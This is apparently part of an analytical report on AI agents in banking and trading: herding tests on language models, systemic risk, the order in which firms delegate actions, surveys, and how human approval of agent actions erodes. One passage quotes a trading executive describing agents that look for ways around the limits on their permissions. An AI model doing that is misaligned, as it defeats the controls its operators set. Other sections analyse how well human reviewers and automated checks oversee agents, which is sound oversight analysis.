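Economists test for herding by having people trade one after another. In a typical version, an asset is worth either £0 or £100, with equal odds. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did.

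Suppose the first two traders have good hints and buy, and the third has a bad hint. Given all three hints, the asset has a 70% chance of being worth £100 and a 30% chance of being worth nothing, so it is worth £70 on average. If the price were still £50, the third trader should ignore the bad hint and buy. But a price that already reflects the first two purchases would be about £84, so the third trader should sell, and would lose money on average by following the crowd and buying.

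In 2025, two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee, gave language models a test of this kind, based on an earlier experiment with financial professionals. The models relied mostly on their private hints and herded less than the professionals had. Explicit instructions to maximise profit could make them herd in versions of the test where following others was profitable.

This is a point in the agents' favour, because human panics involve copying. But the experiment gives each trader a separate hint, while agents in a real market may read the same news with the same model. If 100 different agents each have an independent 10% chance of misreading a central bank's statement, about ten will sell by mistake. If all 100 run the same model, there is a 10% chance that they will all sell by mistake. A test for imitation would not detect this risk, because none of the agents would be copying another.

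Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank of England's tests would focus on herding. Breeden said in June that the Bank was experimenting with simulations alongside Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The three institutions want to know which features of an agent's design make herding more likely, so that developers could change them.

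### Would crises be faster?

In January 2026 MPs on the Treasury Committee said that regulators' "wait-and-see approach" to AI was exposing the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected that description of the Bank of England's work.

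The best reason not to be alarmed is that few firms let AI agents execute trades, and few plan to within a year. Breeden accepts that firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but says this could change quickly.

These facts are less reassuring than they seem. Older trading algorithms, which don't count as agents, already buy and sell without a person approving each order. If a hundred traders ask the same model for advice, they may all sell the same shares, even though each makes the final decision. Their approval slows the selling, but their judgements still depend on the same advice.

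Experts also disagree about how new the problem is. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November that people have always delegated decisions to agents whose aims differed from their own. He called for good governance and compliance with existing rules rather than new ones, according to Legal 500. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents are fundamentally different because they can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand or predict them. A central bank therefore couldn't be sure how markets would respond to its statements. He wants separate market segments that keep a human fallback, and simpler rules for central banks.

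Hall's view is enough for some safeguards, since an exchange can cap an agent's orders without understanding its reasons. But Brunnermeier has a stronger case where the authorities must anticipate a reaction and can't simply stop it. His human fallback would help in a crisis only if there were enough human traders in normal times, and those traders would have to accept slower trading.

Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, already work without anyone needing to know the cause. In the US "flash crash" of May 2010, the price of a major share-index future fell several per cent within minutes and began to recover after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. US share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, as it did four times in March 2020.

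A trading pause gives people time to find a faulty agent, but the same model may sell again when trading resumes. A badly designed pause can also cause selling. In January 2016, China abandoned a new circuit breaker after four trading days, partly because investors seemed to rush to sell before it closed the market. Circuit breakers on exchanges also don't address blocked wages or savings withdrawals. The market-wide kill switches that Breeden has raised would remove buyers as well as sellers if they stopped every agent.

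Faster trading crises are therefore a plausible future risk rather than a present one. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) links the recent rise in risk from advanced AI to cyber security and operational resilience instead. Firms in the survey likewise named cyber risk and critical third parties as the most significant systemic risks from AI.

### Autonomy or shared suppliers?

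Keeping a person in each decision would prevent only some of these problems.

| Problem | Does it need a shared supplier or model? | Does it need autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud outage stops many banks' AI systems | Yes | No |
| Traders all follow one model's bad advice | Yes | No |
| A faulty model update makes agents freeze innocent customers' accounts | Yes, to hit many banks at once | No, but autonomy makes it much worse |
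| Customers' agents empty a bank in minutes | No | Yes |
| Trading agents set off one another's sales in seconds | No | Yes |
| Trading programs learn to collude | No | Yes |

The CrowdStrike outage was a supplier failure of the first kind, and no approval step at the banks would have prevented it.

In the third row, the two risks multiply. Suppose 20 banks each have 100,000 business accounts, and a faulty update makes their agents wrongly choose 2% of them to freeze. Agents that can act alone freeze 40,000 accounts within minutes. If ten employees at each bank check the cases first, and each case takes one employee five minutes, they can freeze at most 2,400 accounts in the first hour, and they would probably notice the error well before then. Staggering the update across banks would also help, as it does with security software.

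Banks can reduce their dependence on suppliers by testing whether they can switch. But keeping a second supplier costs money, and much of the benefit goes to other banks' customers, which is a good reason for regulators to require it. Breeden suggests considering separate backup systems for key firms, or arrangements that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. The bank that steps in would need to use a different supplier.

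## Which actions are handed over first

A bank gives software permission for each type of action separately, so it can let a model decline card payments without human approval but forbid an agent from closing a customer's account. The pressures described earlier suggest which permissions banks grant first.

### Five features of an action

Firms are more likely to hand an action to software when the deadline is too short for people to meet or the volume makes using people expensive. They also delegate more readily when an action can be reversed cheaply, when mistakes cost little, and when staff can check the result soon enough to find a faulty system before it has made many mistakes.

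A mistake can cost the firm little either because it does little harm or because the harm falls on someone else. Wrongly asking a customer for a one-time code does almost no harm to anybody. If the bank wrongly closes her account, it does a lot of harm, mostly to her, and might lose £40 a year in income. The bank has a financial reason to delegate both actions, but only the code request is a good candidate when her losses are counted too.

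*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the tools and on how difficult or expensive the action is to undo in practice, not on who authorises it. For example, a manager's approval doesn't make a transfer easier to recall. People who work with agents seem to apply similar tests. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

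### Ten actions in order

The table gives each action 1, ½ or 0 for each feature. The scores are rough judgements. "Others pay" counts as 1 in the firm's total, because it makes the firm more willing to delegate, but as 0 in the last column, which counts everyone's costs.

| Action | Short deadline | High volume | Reversible | Checkable soon | Mistakes cheap for the firm | Firm's total | Total counting everyone's costs |
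|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for more proof | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Scoring a payment | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 4½ | 4½ |
| Isolating a laptop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Holding a transfer | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | Others pay | 4 | 3 |
| Disabling an employee's account | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 3½ | 3½ |
| Closing a money-laundering alert | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | Others pay | 2½ | 1½ |
| Changing production software | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
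| Moving money or trading | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Filing a suspicious activity report | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | Others pay | 1½ | ½ |
| Closing a customer's account | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | Others pay | 1½ | ½ |

Someone else might reasonably choose different values for several of these numbers. But doubling the weight of any one feature never ranks an action from the bottom half of the table higher than one from the top half.

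The last column matters most for money-laundering alerts, because the launderer's victims bear most of the harm when an agent wrongly closes one. Closing these alerts ranks just after the top five actions to delegate if only the firm's losses count, but below changing production software if everyone's losses count.

The next table compares the predicted order with what firms do now.

| Predicted place | Action | Present practice | Match? |
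|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asking for more proof | Software asks at set risk levels in the system that Tan and colleagues describe | Yes |
| 2 | Scoring a payment | Software scores every card payment at Ant International, according to Han and colleagues | Yes |
| 3= | Isolating a laptop | Microsoft's Defender can do it alone | Yes |
| 3= | Holding a transfer | Software can start the hold, but the FCA expects banks to have staff who can talk to the customer | Partly |
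| 5 | Disabling an employee's account | Defender can do it alone, except for accounts the customer has exempted | Yes |
| 6 | Closing a money-laundering alert | FIS says its agent prepares the case and an investigator decides | Yes |
| 7= | Changing production software | DIGIT reports that coding agents are common; banks' staff still test and release changes | Yes |
| 7= | Moving money or trading | Fewer than 10% of UK firms expect agents to do either, even counting plans, according to Lewis Silkin | Later than predicted |
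| 9= | Filing a suspicious activity report | A person approves it; in PYMNTS, Chang of AWS says that should continue | Yes |
| 9= | Closing a customer's account | One UK bank told Frontier Economics that it doesn't automate these decisions | Yes, on thin evidence |

The features were drawn partly from what firms already do, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Also, only the row on money and trading is based on a survey of what firms permit. Microsoft's documentation describes what Defender can do, but not how many customers allow it to do so.

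That row is also the clearest mismatch. Moving money scores the same as changing software, but firms are more reluctant to hand it over. The score probably gives too little weight to the worst possible loss because it just adds up features. A payment agent could work fast, handle many payments and be easy to check, but still send £10 million to a criminal. Danny Lohrfink, co-founder of the financial-planning company Wealth.com, gives the usual reason for holding back in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*: "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer."

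Older trading algorithms are an exception because they place orders without approval. But they follow narrow rules and strict limits, so a firm can work out most of what they might do.

Phishing alerts don't fit the pattern for money-laundering alerts either. Microsoft's product already closes reports of emails it classifies as harmless, even though a mistake may go unnoticed. The high volume of reports probably explains this, and the firm that chooses to automate the task at least suffers much of the harm if an attack gets through.

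### What executives say they permit

Other surveys suggest that companies have gone much further. On 3 December, the consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of 1,754 senior leaders whose organisations use AI agents. Of these organisations, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts.

The 21% is at least twice the UK share for payments, but they cover different groups. EY surveyed 17 sectors in 25 countries, included only organisations with revenue or budgets of at least $250 million, and left out those without agents. Restricting the UK figure to firms with agents would raise it from under 10% to 12.5% at most. "Initiating" a transaction may also include preparing one that a person then approves. An organisation with a single agent that reorders office supplies could presumably count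 towards the 21%.

More leaders trust agents with transactions than let agents initiate them. EY found that 54% of organisations that reported being able to monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them would trust agents with financial transactions without prior approval. Only 6% of organisations were in that group, and the figure for the rest was 33%, which makes about 34% overall. For regulatory filings, the overall figure is about 25%. That is surprisingly high for an action near the bottom of the table, though most filings are more routine than a report that a customer may be a criminal.

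In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported an agent problem or near miss in the past year. That figure is a poor measure of danger, because it includes wrong actions that somebody blocked in time and the survey didn't measure severity. The figures on containment are more useful. Among organisations that reported a wrong action, 77% of the better-controlled group stopped every one before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. But the better-controlled group contains only about 105 organisations, all the answers are self-reported, and EY sells the kind of advice that the results seem to recommend. EY also says that the comparison doesn't show cause.

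### Why trading firms keep the last decision

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all say they don't let AI decide trades. In Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *AI trong ngành tài chính*, Ron Minsky, who helps run technology at the trading firm Jane Street, describes a "serious security problem" in which agents look for ways around the limits on their permissions. If that is common, a spending limit written into an agent's instructions is much less reliable than one that a separate system enforces.

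The same firms delegate much of the work that leads up to a trade. Morgan's *Tale of two halves* reports that Citadel's chief executive, Ken Griffin, said its agents do in hours or days what takes people with PhDs weeks or months. JPMorgan has tested agents that build investment portfolios, and in a simulation those portfolios outperformed traditional ones. The bank named crowded trades, market manipulation and overconfidence in AI recommendations among the risks, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*.

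So the firms say they separate analysis from decision, but the separation may be smaller in practice than it sounds. If an agent reads the research, chooses the shares and sets the size of the order, a trader who has two minutes to approve it is unlikely to reach a different answer. Outsiders also can't check the firms' statements. In GlobalCapital's *AI adoption soars as capital markets push to automate*, Johannes Kramer, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, says he had the impression that firms often played down their use of AI in front-office trading. His remark was about AI in general, so it doesn't show that anyone has secretly let agents trade.

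In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They know the job well, but they also have a personal interest in believing this.

### How users widen an agent's permissions

The best evidence on how permissions change over time comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no approvals about 20% of the time, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

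Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic is partly right to conclude that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, but not every interruption is a safety check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

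Some of the increase in trust may come from cautious users dropping out. People who dislike the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, so the average could rise even if nobody changed their mind. Programmers can also undo most of what a coding agent does. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though Anthropic used its own model to make that judgement. A bank shouldn't expect or want its payment staff to trust an agent as quickly.

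### Permission without a decision to grant it

Suppose a bank's agent prepares 1,000 refunds a week, worth £38,000 in total. At first, clerks approve every refund. After some months, the manager asks them to review only refunds that are unusual or above £100. Later, she lets the agent pay all refunds up to £100, including unusual ones. In the end, the agent pays every refund, and clerks check a sample afterwards.

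| Arrangement | Refunds a clerk sees before payment | Value the clerk sees before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every refund | 1,000 | £38,000 |
| Approval of exceptions | 200 | £26,000 |
| Approval above £100 | 50 | £20,000 |
| Monitoring | 0 | £0 |

Nobody at the bank decided to let an agent pay out £38,000 a week without approval. The last step removes approval from more than half of the money, though it looks like the smallest because it saves only 50 checks.

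The manager can defend each step by pointing to a clean record, but that record is weaker evidence than it seems. If clerks have found no mistakes in 1,000 refunds, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 330, even if the clerks were paying attention. And 1,000 correct refunds of £15 are little guide to how the agent will handle one of £4,000.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its policy states. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, it suggests looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and testing reviewers with proposals that are wrong but harmless.

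Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 hired professional testers, replacing one routine request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check caught 89%. That gap is very large, even considering that Anthropic was testing its own product and that the testers, who weren't working on their own projects, had less to lose than a clerk who might answer for a wrong payment.

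Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe. But people may be better at judging one plan than fifty separate commands, so a bank could ask a clerk to approve a plan for handling a whole complaint instead of each search and letter.

Users had also been removing the approval step themselves. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. In August Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team plans. It remained optional for large organisations at first, but Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too. Administrators can switch it off, but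 if a firm never looks at the setting, its supplier could widen the agent's permissions without the firm noticing.

Some business agents skip the early stages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 products, including six that often run without anyone involved in the task once a person has set their triggers and limits. An employee who connects such an agent to an inbox makes one decision that covers all later emails.

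### What takes permission back

In October 2026, Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan restricted outside AI agents' access to customers' accounts, after Meta launched an AI assistant called Muse. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, Bank of America will keep its restriction until it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. The bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Citi still lets certain approved services read account data.

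Some customers had already given agents their usernames and passwords, so the banks were blocking access that these customers thought they had authorised. The banks did this without known widespread losses. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers, and the head of the broker Charles Schwab said it was not blocking a high number of agents.

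The banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to The Paypers. If agents pushed the banks into paying 3% on that money, the interest would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The restriction serves both safety and profit, so it isn't evidence of which matters more to the banks.

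A firm can also decide in advance when an AI system's permissions will be reduced. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A bank could cut its refund agent's limit from £100 to £20 after two wrong payments in a week, and keep it there until a manager has found the cause. This would work only if the bank still had enough clerks to handle the refunds the agent no longer could.

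If a regulator required approval for all payments above £100, every firm at the monitoring stage would have to move back one stage at the same time, whatever its record. Without a rule, a firm that tightens its limits after a rival's incident is the only one paying for extra staff.

### Expectations to 2030

Mills expects that many firms could have moved much further towards autonomy by 2030, with AI in almost every function, though few parts of finance will become fully autonomous. The review predicts more automation for tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or matter to a customer's outcome. This pattern is close to the order in the table.

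In other forecasts, the handover comes sooner. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that 76% of 300 banking leaders surveyed expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031.

FT Longitude did that research with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks. A separate survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that autonomous agents will become mainstream in finance within five years, according to Berchem in *An eye on AI in financial services*.

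The banks in the SAS and Microsoft research are far from ready for what they expect. Only 18% have fully working governance for their AI, and 42% have no defined way to switch off a model that exceeds its limits. "Autonomous credit decisions" could mean a scoring model that refuses small loans, a much smaller change than an agent that runs a lending business.

Forecasts of how many firms will use agents don't show how much those agents will be allowed to do. Reuters reported a Gartner prediction that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026, and the UK survey found 80%, but hardly any of those UK firms had given their agents broad autonomy.

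Bank of America, Chang and Lohrfink hold a third view, that people will keep approving the most important actions, such as payments, trades and decisions on suspicious cases. But firms' risk managers may already be moving away from human approval. At meetings in late 2025, several participants from banks and insurers said risk management should put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

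These views are mostly about different actions, so they conflict less than they appear to. By 2030, software will probably hold transfers, isolate laptops and close many routine alerts under human monitoring, while people still approve large payments and account closures. It is harder to predict whether those people will properly review what they approve.

The next UK survey, due in 2028 if the regulators keep to their two-year cycle, will be an early test of the faster forecasts. If the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents rose from 2% in 2026 to 76% in 2031, it would reach about 9% in 2028 at a constant rate of growth, or about 32% if it rose by the same number of percentage points each year. A share still near 2% would count against those forecasts, although the two surveys define autonomy differently.

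Another test is whether the US banks let outside agents make payments once the law settles who pays for an agent's mistakes. If they do, liability was the main obstacle. If they still refuse, protecting their deposits probably matters more to them.

Approval records would show whether people still control money in practice. Suppose a bank reports in 2030 that a person approves every large transfer. If reviewers spend several minutes on each one, reject one in 50 and catch most of the fake transfers the bank plants as a test, human control has lasted and the sceptics of full autonomy were right. If they spend four seconds and catch almost none, the agent is in effect moving the money without human control.
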